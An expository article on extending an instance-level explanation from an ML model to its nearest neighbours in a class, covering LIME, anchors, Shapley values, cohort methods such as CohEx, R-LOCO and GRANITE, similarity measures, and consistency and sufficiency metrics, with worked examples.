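# Extending an explanation from one instance to its nearest neighbours in a class

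## What is claimed when an explanation is extended to similar cases

A machine-learning model, such as an image classifier or a language model, produces an output without giving a reason for it. Explainable AI tries to supply the reason afterwards. Many of its methods explain why a model responded as it did to a single input, such as a photograph, loan application or prompt. Strictly, the explanation covers only that input. To find out whether it applies more widely, a researcher can check whether it also holds for the most similar inputs in the same class.

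### Instances, classes and explanations

An instance is one input to a model, such as an image, a table row or a prompt. A class is a set of instances that researchers group by true label (all photographs that show a savannah), by the model's prediction (all photographs that the model labels "savannah", rightly or wrongly) or by task. Grouping by task is common with language models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a task is a human-defined concept, such as arithmetic addition. It has no formal specification, and a dataset of example inputs and outputs stands in for it.

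A local explanation describes why the model gave its output on one instance. It is often a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The paper's method, LIME, makes altered copies of the instance (for a photograph, copies with some patches greyed out) and records the model's output on each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores.

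Other explanations describe the inside of the model. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extract one circuit per prompt from language models. They score every component for its effect on the answer and keep the highest-scoring share, such as the top 10%. The resulting circuit is a local explanation. They then make a claim about a class by building a circuit for the whole task from the components that recur in at least a set proportion of the per-prompt circuits.

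*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives a simpler example. A classifier names the biome shown in a landscape photograph. It labels one photograph "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Because this explanation is a plain property of the image, anyone can tell whether another photograph has it.

### The procedure

Extending the zebra explanation to similar photographs takes six steps.

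1. Explain one instance. The classifier labels a photograph "savannah", and the explanation method returns "contains a zebra".
2. Fix a measure of similarity. Two photographs may be close in their pixels, in what they depict or in the model's internal representation of them, and each measure picks out different neighbours.
3. Retrieve the nearest neighbours: the k photographs in the class, say ten, that lie closest to the first one.
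4. Apply the explanation to each neighbour.
5. Count the neighbours that agree.
6. Decide what the count supports.

The instruction to apply the explanation is ambiguous, and two researchers who interpret it differently can get very different counts.

### What agreement with the neighbours can mean

In the loosest sense, extending an explanation to neighbouring cases means claiming prediction agreement, which is that the model gives the neighbours the same label as the original. Explanation agreement is a stricter claim that the explanation method returns the same explanation when it is run again on each neighbour. Transfer is the claim that the original explanation, applied unchanged and without rerunning the method, accounts for what the model does on the neighbour.

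Suppose that the ten neighbours of the zebra photograph turn out as follows. The figures are invented.

| Neighbours | Model's label | Explanation from a fresh run | Effect of painting out the zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with a zebra on open grass | savannah | contains a zebra | label changes in 3 |
| 2 with a zebra beside a baobab tree | savannah | contains a baobab tree | label never changes |
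| 4 with giraffes and no zebra | savannah | contains a giraffe | no zebra to paint out |

Prediction agreement is ten out of ten and explanation agreement is four out of ten. Transfer is six out of ten if a neighbour only has to contain a zebra and get the label "savannah", but three out of ten if the label must also depend on the zebra. The measures differ most clearly on the giraffe photographs, which get the same label but a different fresh explanation, and contain no zebra for the original explanation to refer to.

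Prediction agreement is the easiest of these results to obtain and the least informative, since a researcher could count it without having explained anything. It carries no information if the class consists of the photographs that the model labels "savannah", because every neighbour from that class then has the matching label by construction. If the class consists of photographs that truly show a savannah, a high count is evidence of the model's accuracy in that part of the data, but not of the role of zebras.

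Explanation agreement depends on what counts as "the same" explanation. This is easy to decide for short verbal properties but hard for heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that two maps can highlight the same locations even though different visual features there drove the decisions, and that two maps can look far apart because the same object is on the left of one image and on the right of the other. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses sets of concepts as explanations, calls an explanation generalizable if it applies across different samples of the same behaviour. It tests this by splitting the images of a behaviour into two halves and comparing the most frequent explanations in each. Longer explanations tend to score worse on this test because two sets that differ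 in a single concept count as different.

Disagreement between explanations generated separately for similar inputs is also not always a fault. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a decision tree whose first split tests whether the second feature exceeds 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so accurate explanations of the two should differ.

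Fresh explanations can also fail in the opposite way, by agreeing with each other while being wrong. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) examines Shapley values, a game-theoretic method that scores a feature by averaging its effect over all subsets of the other features. The paper's example is a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when feature 6 is positive. When feature 6 is negative, the model ignores features 3 and 4, but their Shapley values are generally not zero because the averaging includes cases where feature 6 is positive. The unwanted score for feature 3 is proportional to the distance between its value and its mean. Neighbours with similar values of feature 3 therefore receive similar unwanted scores, and a researcher who compares them will find agreement.

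Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) formalise the transfer of an explanation from one instance to another in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. They write $e_{x_0}(x)$ for the explanation computed for instance $x_0$ and applied to another instance $x$. If the explanation is a list of weights, this means multiplying the weights found for $x_0$ by the feature values of $x$ and comparing the result with the model's actual output $g(x)$. The explanation passes at $x$ if a measure of the match reaches a chosen threshold. They then ask how large a region around $x_0$ can be before the explanation stops passing. One benefit of knowing this is what they call "explanation reuse", which means that nobody has to compute a new explanation for each instance inside the region.

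A researcher first has to settle whether an explanation like "contains a zebra" means that a zebra is enough for the label or that the label depends on the zebra. In the baobab photographs, the first claim may well be true, but the second is false because the label stays the same when the zebra is removed. Dasgupta and colleagues measure sufficiency, which counts such photographs in favour of the explanation if the label matches, regardless of which explanation a fresh run would return. That is reasonable for the claim that a zebra is enough, but it does not show that the model used the zebra in those photographs. A researcher who wants to know about mechanism needs an intervention, such as painting the zebra out.

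### What a researcher may conclude

If the count is high, on whichever reading, the researcher may conclude that the explanation was right about the original photograph, that it is right about the ten neighbours, or that it is right about savannah photographs in general. One of these conclusions can be true while another is false.

A conclusion about the neighbours alone needs the least inference, because the researcher has examined every one. If painting out the zebra changes the label in all ten neighbouring photographs, then the label depends on the zebra in those ten, though it may not in others.

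To extend the explanation to the whole class, the researcher has to generalise from the ten photographs to ones that nobody checked. The ten are a poor sample of the class because they were chosen for their resemblance to a photograph of a zebra. A class of savannah photographs may consist largely of empty grassland and acacia trees, so an explanation that holds for all the nearest neighbours may not apply to most of the class.

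Agreement among the neighbours supports the explanation of the original photograph only if that agreement would have been less likely had the explanation been wrong. Suppose the classifier actually responds to dry grass, and the explanation method tends to pick out whatever animal is in the foreground. Zebra photographs nearly always contain dry grass, so all ten neighbours could get the label "savannah" and the explanation "contains a zebra", even though the explanation is false for all of them and for the original. Painting out the zebras would expose the error, but running the same method ten more times would not.

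### Local, regional and global explanations

Conclusions about similar cases differ in scope, which is the set of instances the explanation is claimed to cover. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the two ends of the scale. In that paper, an explanation is a simple model that approximates a complex one. It is local to an instance $x^*$ if it approximates the complex model well on the ball $B_r(x^*)$, the set of all inputs within distance $r$ of $x^*$, and global if it does so on the whole region of inputs for which the complex model is intended.

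On this definition, even a local explanation makes a claim about neighbours within $r$. In practice, this seldom settles whether the explanation is meant to apply to a given second instance. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that feature-attribution methods sometimes leave the region unspecified, which makes it impossible to tell. The region may also contain no other real instances. LIME, for example, checks its weighted sum against altered copies of one photograph, and a good fit to those copies is no evidence about a photograph of another zebra.

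Ribeiro and colleagues warned that faithfulness near one instance does not imply faithfulness everywhere, since a feature can matter locally and not globally, or the reverse. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, give a version of this in probabilities. Take a small set of features $K$ as the explanation of the label $f(x)$. Its local relevance is

$$P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid z_K = x_K)}\,[f(z) = f(x)],$$

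the probability that a random instance $z$, drawn so that it shares the values of $x$ on $K$, gets the same label. The global relevance of $K$ is the average of this quantity when $x$ too is drawn at random. In their example a model refuses a loan to an applicant whose debts are low but whose income falls below a threshold. Income alone explains this refusal well, because other applicants with that income will very probably meet the same decision. Across all applicants, income alone may explain little if the decision depends on income and debt together. For the group with high income and low debt, say, it takes both features to predict the consistent approvals.

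Regional explanations, also known as cohort explanations, cover a group of instances and fall between explanations of a single instance and explanations of the whole model. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness. One explanation per instance fits best but gives the reader no overview, while a single explanation for everything is short but can misdescribe subgroups. They construct a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the fraction of relatives who have it. Age matters more globally, but the pattern differs between groups. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a weak one, and neither matters much for older patients, because small changes would not alter their prediction.

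To extend an explanation from one instance to its nearest neighbours is to claim that it holds across a region centred on that instance. Amoukou and Brunel instead form regions by grouping instances with similar feature importance, and they note that members of a group need not lie close together in the input space. Two photographs that look nothing alike may get their label for the same reason, and a search among the nearest neighbours of one will miss the other.

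### Why people want the wider claim

Some decisions need only the narrow claim. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction, as when a doctor decides whether to act on a model's output for one patient, from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Zhou and colleagues argue that people usually want the wider claim and rarely study an explanation for the sake of one specific input. They support this with examples of how people use explanations. In one set of chest X-rays, most of the COVID-19 cases come from a single hospital and carry its watermark. Someone who says that a model relies on the watermark means that it does so on any image with the mark. If gender weighs heavily in one loan decision, there is reason to suspect discrimination, but establishing it requires evidence from a population of applicants. A doctor who learns a new sign of early cancer from an accurate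 model has to apply it to patients the model has never seen.

People generalise from explanations of single cases whether or not anyone checks that the generalisation holds. Zhou and colleagues took an impression formed from a single film-review sentence and turned it into a precise rule about strongly positive words. The rule was correct for 3.1% of the words it covered. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites earlier findings that users turn explanations of single instances into unsupported beliefs about the model as a whole.

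## How the nearest neighbours are chosen

The way a researcher picks neighbours affects how many of them agree with an explanation. The researcher has to choose a measure of similarity, whether to use real or synthetic neighbours, how far to look, and whether "class" means the true label or the model's prediction.

### Real instances or synthetic copies

LIME's neighbourhood consists entirely of altered copies of the instance it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues first rewrite the instance as a list of ones, with a one for each recognisable part, such as a word or a patch of similar pixels. Each copy keeps a random selection of the ones and sets the rest to zero, which removes those parts. The weighted sum $g$ that LIME fits to the model's outputs is the one that minimises

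$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with a cap on how many parts may have a non-zero weight. Here $f(z)$ is the model's output on the copy $z$, $z'$ is the copy's list of ones and zeros, and $D$ is a distance from the original $x$ (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images). The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly a copy's influence fades. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has 37% of the weight of one identical to the original, and a copy at distance $2\sigma$ has about 2%.

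Every copy contains a subset of the original's parts, so a copy of the zebra photograph can lose the zebra or the grass, but it cannot gain a giraffe or show a different zebra. Some copies show the zebra without the grass, which is rare in real savannah photographs, so they help separate the effects of the two. But the copies are poor evidence about other photographs, and many look unlike anything in the data. Amoukou and Brunel object that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features. In a table of loan applicants, this could produce an 18-year-old with thirty years of employment. They also note that different runs on the same instance can give different explanations because the copies are random.

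The researcher wants to extend the explanation to real neighbours, but their features vary together, as zebras and dry grass do. Painting the zebra out of each real neighbour separates the two features while keeping to photographs the researcher cares about.

### How wide the neighbourhood is

The width of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Take a model with a single input, $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, and explain its behaviour around $x = 0$ by fitting a straight line to it over the interval from $-h$ to $h$, with every point counting equally. The function is symmetric about the origin, so the best line passes through the origin, and its least-squares slope is

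$$\frac{\int_{-h}^{h} x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{-h}^{h} x^2\,dx} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{5}h^5 - 2h^3}{\tfrac{2}{3}h^3} = \frac{3h^2}{5} - 3.$$

| Half-width $h$ | Slope of the line | Share of the variance in $f$ that the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 99% |
| √5 (about 2.24) | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | +2.4 | 51% |

At $h = 1$, the explanation is that raising $x$ lowers the output. At $h = \sqrt{5}$, it is that $x$ makes no difference, and at $h = 3$, that raising $x$ raises the output. Each line is the best straight-line fit to the curve over its own interval. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises on either side, so a wider interval includes more of the rising parts. The same change can occur with any curve that switches between rising and falling.

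The last column gives some warning, because the line fits well only at the narrowest width. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest estimating how well the weighted sum matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Even when the fit is good, the choice of width depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who could earn £500 more needs to know how the model behaves close to their present income, while someone deciding whether to change career needs to know about a much wider range, over which the effect of income may be reversed.

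LIME's $\sigma$ has the same role as $h$. Amoukou and Brunel describe it as hard to tune, particularly with many features. They also cite a theoretical study by Garreau and Luxburg, which found that changing one of LIME's parameters can make the coefficient of an important variable vanish.

### A fixed number or a fixed radius

When the neighbours are real instances, the researcher controls the width of the neighbourhood by fixing either the number of neighbours or the greatest distance allowed. A fixed number of neighbours may be close together or far apart. Suppose that the ten nearest neighbours of a typical loan applicant all earn within £400 of them, while those of the highest earner in the dataset earn up to £60,000 less. If all ten neighbours agree in both cases, the agreement covers a much wider range of incomes for the high earner than for the typical applicant.

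A fixed radius sets how similar a neighbour must be and lets the number of neighbours vary. An unusual instance may have only two neighbours within the radius, or none, and unusual instances are often the ones people most want explained. An extended explanation therefore needs to come with the distance to the furthest neighbour if k is fixed, or the number of neighbours found if the radius is fixed. Anchors are rules that nearly guarantee the prediction wherever their conditions hold. They avoid the choice between k and a radius because they use a condition instead of a distance.

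### Why distance means less with many features

A fixed k and a fixed radius both rely on near neighbours being clearly nearer than everything else. With many features, this can stop being true. Suppose that an instance has $d$ independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. For two random instances, the squared difference in one feature has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. Squared Euclidean distance adds these differences up, so it has mean $d/6$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{7d/180}$. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is

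$$\frac{\sqrt{7d/180}}{d/6} \approx \frac{1.18}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

If features are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range, the standard deviation of the squared Euclidean distance between two random instances is 84% of the mean for 2 features, 12% for 100 and 1.2% for 10,000. With 10,000 features, nearly every pair of instances is therefore about equally far apart. The nearest neighbour is only slightly nearer than a random instance, and a little noise can change which ten instances are nearest.

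Real data are usually less extreme. Adjacent pixels tend to resemble each other, so a photograph has fewer independent dimensions than pixels. But Euclidean distance still weights all features equally, whether or not the model uses them. Meng and colleagues consider Euclidean distance meaningful for MNIST, a dataset of small, centred images of handwritten digits, but warn that in harder tasks two images with similar content may be far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Even on 200 MNIST images of sevens and nines, every grouping method they tried, including their own, produced unbalanced groups.

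### Distance inside the model, and the identical class test

A researcher can instead measure distance in a hidden layer, a set of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 measures of similarity based on inputs, hidden layers or gradients. They studied explanations that justify a prediction by showing the user a similar training instance. Such an explanation makes no sense if the model labels an image "cat" and the training image shows a dog.

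Their identical class test rules this out. It takes a test instance and finds the training instance that the measure ranks as most similar. The measure passes if the true label of that training instance matches the model's prediction for the test instance. The researchers ran the test on logistic regression and neural networks, using two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR10), two text datasets (TREC and AGNews) and two tabular datasets (Vehicle and Segment). They repeated the procedure ten times, sampling 500 test instances each time.

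They added a harder version, the identical subclass test. They randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained models on these, and checked whether the most similar training instance came from the same original class. The table gives average pass rates for nine of the measures.

| Measure of similarity | Identical class test | Identical subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |
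| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers together | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Euclidean distance, input | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Dot product, input | 33.6% | 34.6% |
| Fisher kernel | 22.6% | 18.0% |

A loss gradient lists how much the model's error on an instance would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. An influence function estimates how much the error on the test instance would grow if a given instance were left out of the training set. The Fisher kernel rescales two gradients and multiplies them together.

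Hanawa and colleagues report that the dot products, the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the plain dot product of gradients perform poorly. A dot product equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by their lengths, so a training instance with a very long vector can rank above a better match for almost any test instance. With the gradient-based measures on CIFAR10, a few such instances repeatedly ranked as the most similar, whatever the class of the test instance. Replacing the dot product with a cosine removes the effect of length. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR10, this raised the Fisher kernel's pass rate from 20% to 93%, but the influence function's only from 10% to 12%.

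Pass rates varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Euclidean distance between raw pixels passed 93% of the time on MNIST but only 26% on CIFAR10, which consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR10 rate was 75% in the last hidden layer of the small network and 100% in the last hidden layer of a larger network, MobileNetV2.

Searching within one class already guarantees that the classes match, if class means the predicted label or if the prediction is correct. The subclass results are therefore more relevant, and on these the last hidden layer has no advantage over the raw input. This is probably because the layer only has to separate the two merged classes, so it can lose the differences within them. Measures that use all the hidden layers together work better, but on some datasets they rank the training instances in much the same order for a trained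 network as for one with random weights. For Euclidean distance on MNIST, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79. Neighbours chosen in this way may reflect the input more than what the network has learned.

Hanawa and colleagues present both class tests as minimum requirements for explanations users will find plausible. A measure can pass both tests without finding instances for which the model relied on the same features.

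### True label or predicted class

Whether "class" means the true label or the predicted one matters most where the model makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a zebra in a city zoo "savannah". If the researcher groups photographs by true label, the neighbours are other city scenes, and the model may label most of them correctly. The explanation "contains a zebra" is for the label "savannah", so it doesn't apply to the correctly labelled ones. If the researcher groups by prediction, most of the neighbours may be real savannahs. To find out whether zebras cause the same mistake in other photographs, the researcher needs neighbours that share both the true label and the prediction, which here are city photographs that the model labels "savannah".

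Grouping by prediction also removes counterexamples. A zebra photograph that the model labels "forest" counts against the claim that a zebra is enough for the model to predict "savannah", but a search restricted to photographs labelled "savannah" will never return it. A fair test of that claim has to include zebra photographs with any predicted label. The restriction does no harm when testing the claim that the label depends on the zebra, because painting out the zebra can only remove the label "savannah" from a photograph that has it.

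### CohEx: regions that share an average explanation

In the methods described so far, the researcher chooses a neighbourhood before examining the explanations. Other methods use the explanations to choose the neighbourhood. CohEx, developed by Meng and colleagues, divides a dataset into cohorts that are compact in the input space and have similar feature attributions.

1. Pick k random instances as centres and assign every other instance to the nearest centre. These groups are the first cohorts. (Here k is the number of cohorts.)
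2. Compute a feature attribution for each instance, using only the members of its own cohort as background data.
3. Average the attributions in each cohort. The average is the cohort's explanation.
4. Regroup the instances by supervised clustering. The algorithm adds and removes centres at random and keeps the changes that bring attributions within each cohort closer together. Each instance still belongs to the nearest centre in the input space.
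5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the grouping stops improving, then start again from new random centres. Keep the best result.

Step 2 exists because methods such as LIME and SHAP (a widely used way of computing Shapley values) use data from outside the cohort. As a result, two models that behave identically inside a cohort could get different explanations for that cohort.

CohEx was tested on an invented patient dataset, hourly bike rentals and MNIST. On the bike data, the mean squared gap between an instance's attribution and its cohort's average was 0.32 for CohEx, against 0.48 to 1.16 for three other methods. Another test scrambled each model's behaviour outside a cohort and measured how far the cohort's explanation moved. CohEx scored 0.50 and the others between 2.5 and 3.6, where lower is better.

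CohEx's cohorts are less stable than those of REPID, a method based on decision trees. Agreement between repeated runs on the same data was measured with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. CohEx scored 0.44 on the bike data and 0.33 on MNIST, while REPID scored 1 on both. With CohEx, the random start can therefore change which instances are grouped together.

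Meng and colleagues also argue that averaging explanations over similar instances makes them more reliable. A small change to the input can change feature attributions a lot. They suggest that averaging explanations could reduce this noise, just as averaging the outputs of many weak models, each trained on a different resample of the data, reduces the errors peculiar to any one model.

The analogy is imperfect because the weak models all predict the same target, while two neighbouring instances may have different correct explanations, in which case averaging would blur a real difference. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the neighbours share, such as the unwanted Shapley scores that similar instances receive for a feature the model ignores.

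### R-LOCO: regions of similar feature importance

R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out Covariates), which Amoukou and Brunel presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, groups instances by how important each feature is for them.

1. Train one predictor on all the features, and then one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each instance, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. An instance with six features now has a list of six importance scores.
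3. Cluster the instances by these lists instead of by their original values.
4. Average the scores in each cluster and use the result as the explanation for every member.
5. Assign a new instance to the cluster with the smallest total distance from it in the input space.

The method needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so a researcher can use it without being able to query the model.

The test used three artificial functions for which the important features at each point were known. The simplest was the earlier example, in which the sign of feature 6 decides which pair of features the model uses. The table shows the average share of the truly important features that each method ranked at the top. The two middle rows differ only in how R-LOCO forms its clusters.

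| Method | Simplest function | With squares and roots | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO, told the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by importance | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by input | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Clustering by importance did better than clustering by input on all three functions, but by only two percentage points on the hardest. The result for the true regions suggests that most of the remaining error came from badly drawn regions. All three functions switch between separate formulas at a sharp boundary, which suits a method based on regions.

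In the simplest function, only feature 6 distinguishes the two regions in the input space, and variation in the other features obscures this difference. The importance scores differ much more clearly between the regions, with features 1 and 2 scoring high in one and features 3 and 4 in the other.

Amoukou and Brunel also give a case where importance scores fail. In the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$, raising $x_2$ raises the output when $x_1$ is positive and lowers it when $x_1$ is negative. Both features have an importance of $x_2^2$ in either case, because squaring removes the sign. R-LOCO would therefore group instances for which $x_2$ has opposite effects. Amoukou and Brunel fix this by adding signed scores to the list.

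Real data has no known correct explanation to compare against, so the methods were tested by masking the features each ranked highest and measuring how much the model's performance fell. On a diabetes dataset, masking R-LOCO's top features reduced performance the most. On the California dataset, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and a rival regional method was slightly better after that.

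### GRANITE: regions where explanation methods agree

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same model. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026, AISTATS) looks for regions where the methods agree. It traces their disagreement to interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and to dependence between the features in the data.

An example of interaction is the model $f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One method draws a curve for each instance, showing how the output changes as $x_1$ varies and the other features stay fixed. Another draws the average of these curves. The individual curves have slopes of 3 or −3, but their average is flat, so $x_1$ appears to have no effect. If the researcher splits the data into two regions by the value of $x_2$, every individual curve matches the average for its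 region.

GRANITE finds such splits automatically.

1. Choose two explanation methods that differ in how they treat interaction, or in how they treat dependence.
2. Compute both on a sample of the data.
3. Try splitting the data at various values of each feature. For each split, recompute both explanations within the two parts and measure how far they disagree.
4. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement, and then split each part in the same way.
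5. Stop at a set depth or when a part would contain too few instances, and undo splits that achieved little.

The result is a decision tree, so each region has a readable description. On the bike-rental data, one split separated working days, when rentals peaked at rush hour, from other days, when they peaked in the afternoon.

Herbinger and colleagues then learned regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. For a model built from boosted decision trees, the disagreement between individual and average curves fell to 30% of its original size after one level of splitting, 12% after two and 4% after three. Across all the models and pairs of methods in this experiment, 2% to 16% remained after three levels.

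When the individual curves in a region agree with the average curve, the average describes a feature's effect on every instance there, which is close to what a researcher wants when extending an explanation to neighbours. The GRANITE paper acknowledges that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If effects change smoothly, GRANITE may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

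### The circularity problem

If a researcher groups instances because their explanations match, the match is not evidence that the explanations are right. A broken explanation method might give each of 1,001 photographs a random zebra score between 0 and 1. If the photograph under study scores 0.5, the ten photographs with the closest scores will differ from it by about 0.003 on average, which looks like excellent agreement. Ten photographs chosen without looking at the scores would differ by about 0.25.

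Some of the results for CohEx and R-LOCO have this weakness. CohEx searches for cohorts with a small gap between individual and average attributions, so a small gap partly shows that the search worked. Amoukou and Brunel report that importance scores varied less within clusters based on importance (a variance of 0.002) than within clusters based on input (0.012), as one would expect from clustering on those scores. The comparison with known answers is much better evidence for R-LOCO because the clustering never used those answers.

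Choosing neighbours by the model's internal representation causes a similar problem. A network computes its output from the last hidden layer, so two photographs with nearly the same values there will get nearly the same output, whatever produced those values. If the explanation method also uses that layer, its explanations will tend to match too. The photographs might be neighbours because they all show dry grass, while a faulty method attributes the output to the zebra in every one. Grouping prompts by the similarity of their circuits carries the same risk.

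The cosine of loss gradients, which scored highest on the identical class test, depends on the labels. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals the cosine similarity of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine similarity of two error vectors. Each error vector is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one for the instance's label and zeros elsewhere. The similarity of the error vectors is never negative when the labels match and can be negative when they differ. The measure therefore favours instances with matching labels, which makes its near-perfect score on a test of matching labels less impressive than it looks. It also contains information beyond the error vectors, since it scored highest on the subclass test too, where the error vectors alone did no better than chance.

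The remedy is to choose the neighbours by one criterion and test the explanation by another, on instances not used in any earlier choice. The GRANITE experiment meets part of this standard by measuring disagreement on test data, which shows that the regions do not merely fit chance patterns in the training data. But the researchers used low disagreement both to choose the regions and to test them, so the experiment would not detect an error that both explanation methods share.

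For the zebra photograph, a researcher could set aside half of the dataset and use the other half to choose the explanation, the distance measure and k. The distance could be based on captions written by people, which do not depend on the classifier. The researcher would then retrieve the ten nearest photographs from the half set aside, paint out any zebras and record whether the label changes. Choosing neighbours this way would not itself make the label likely to change if the classifier ignores zebras.

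A negative result would be harder to interpret. The classifier may handle photographs with similar captions in different ways, so the explanation could be right about the original photograph and still fail on several of its neighbours.

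## Formal measures of how far an explanation holds

Ten neighbours are a small and unrepresentative sample of the cases an explanation might cover. Dasgupta and colleagues measure how widely an explanation holds across a whole population of instances, using two probabilities they call consistency and sufficiency. Other researchers have set upper bounds on the error that an explanation fitted to one set of instances can make on new ones.

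### Consistency and sufficiency

The framework has a classifier $f$, which gives an instance $x$ the label $f(x)$, and an explainer $e$, which gives it the explanation $e(x)$. A probability distribution $\mu$ describes how often each instance occurs in practice. Local consistency is the probability that a random instance with the same explanation as $x$ also gets the same label:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\bigr].$$

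Local sufficiency includes every instance to which the explanation of $x$ applies, even if the explainer returns something else for that instance. With $A(x', e(x))$ meaning that the explanation of $x$ applies to $x'$, it is

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, A(x', e(x))\bigr].$$

Global consistency and global sufficiency are the averages of these quantities over all $x$, weighted by $\mu$.

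Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs of zebras (the figures are invented). The explainer returns "contains a zebra" for 60 of them, and the classifier labels 57 of those "savannah". The other 40 show zebras in zoos. The explainer returns "contains a fence" for these, and the classifier labels only 13 of them "savannah". For a photograph with the explanation "contains a zebra" and the label "savannah", consistency is 57/60, or 0.95, because it covers only the photographs given the same explanation. Sufficiency covers all the photographs that contain a zebra, so it is 70/100, or 0.70. Consistency is higher because the explainer returns a different explanation for most of the zebra photographs that the classifier does not label "savannah". A researcher who wants to apply the original explanation unchanged to a neighbour needs sufficiency.

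Global consistency is also the probability that someone who sees only the explanation guesses the label correctly, if they guess at random in proportion to how often each label accompanies that explanation. The best strategy is to always guess the most common label for that explanation, which produces 50% to 100% as many errors as guessing at random in this way. A consistency of 0.9 therefore means that the best strategy is wrong 5% to 10% of the time.

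### Anchors, precision and coverage

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions nearly guarantee the model's prediction, whatever the rest of the instance contains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed these rules in *Anchors* (2018) because users of LIME could not tell where its explanations stopped applying. In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a review that contains "not bad". A reader might expect "not" to count as positive elsewhere, which is wrong for a review that contains "not good". The anchor for the first review requires both "not" and "bad", so a reader can see that it doesn't apply to the "not good" review.

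Let $A(z) = 1$ if an instance $z$ meets all the conditions of rule $A$, and let $D$ be a distribution of instances on which to test the rule. Its precision and coverage are

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}[f(z) = f(x)], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}[A(z) = 1].$$

A rule is an anchor for $x$ if it applies to $x$ and its precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. They prefer the anchor with the greatest coverage. There are too many possible rules to try them all, so their basic search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. It stops once the rule very probably meets the threshold, which helps keep the rule short, and short rules tend to have wide coverage.

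If $D$ is the distribution of real instances, precision equals local sufficiency. This is roughly the case for tables, where the method samples rows from a validation set. For text, the method keeps the words in the anchor and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech. For images, it keeps the patches in the anchor and superimposes another picture on the rest of the photograph. An anchor for "beagle" can therefore have high precision on unrealistic composites that all contain pieces of the same dog. High precision on these composites is not evidence about photographs of other beagles, which do not contain those pieces.

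Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from the Adult dataset of US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The record describes a married 38-year-old man with a high-school education who works 50 hours a week in farming or fishing. The model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicts that he earns $50,000 or less. The researchers ran the anchor method on this record with two thresholds.

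| | Short rule | Long rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Conditions | at most a high-school education | at most a high-school education, no capital gains, survey weight up to 116,736 |
| Test records to which the rule applies | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, records with the same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
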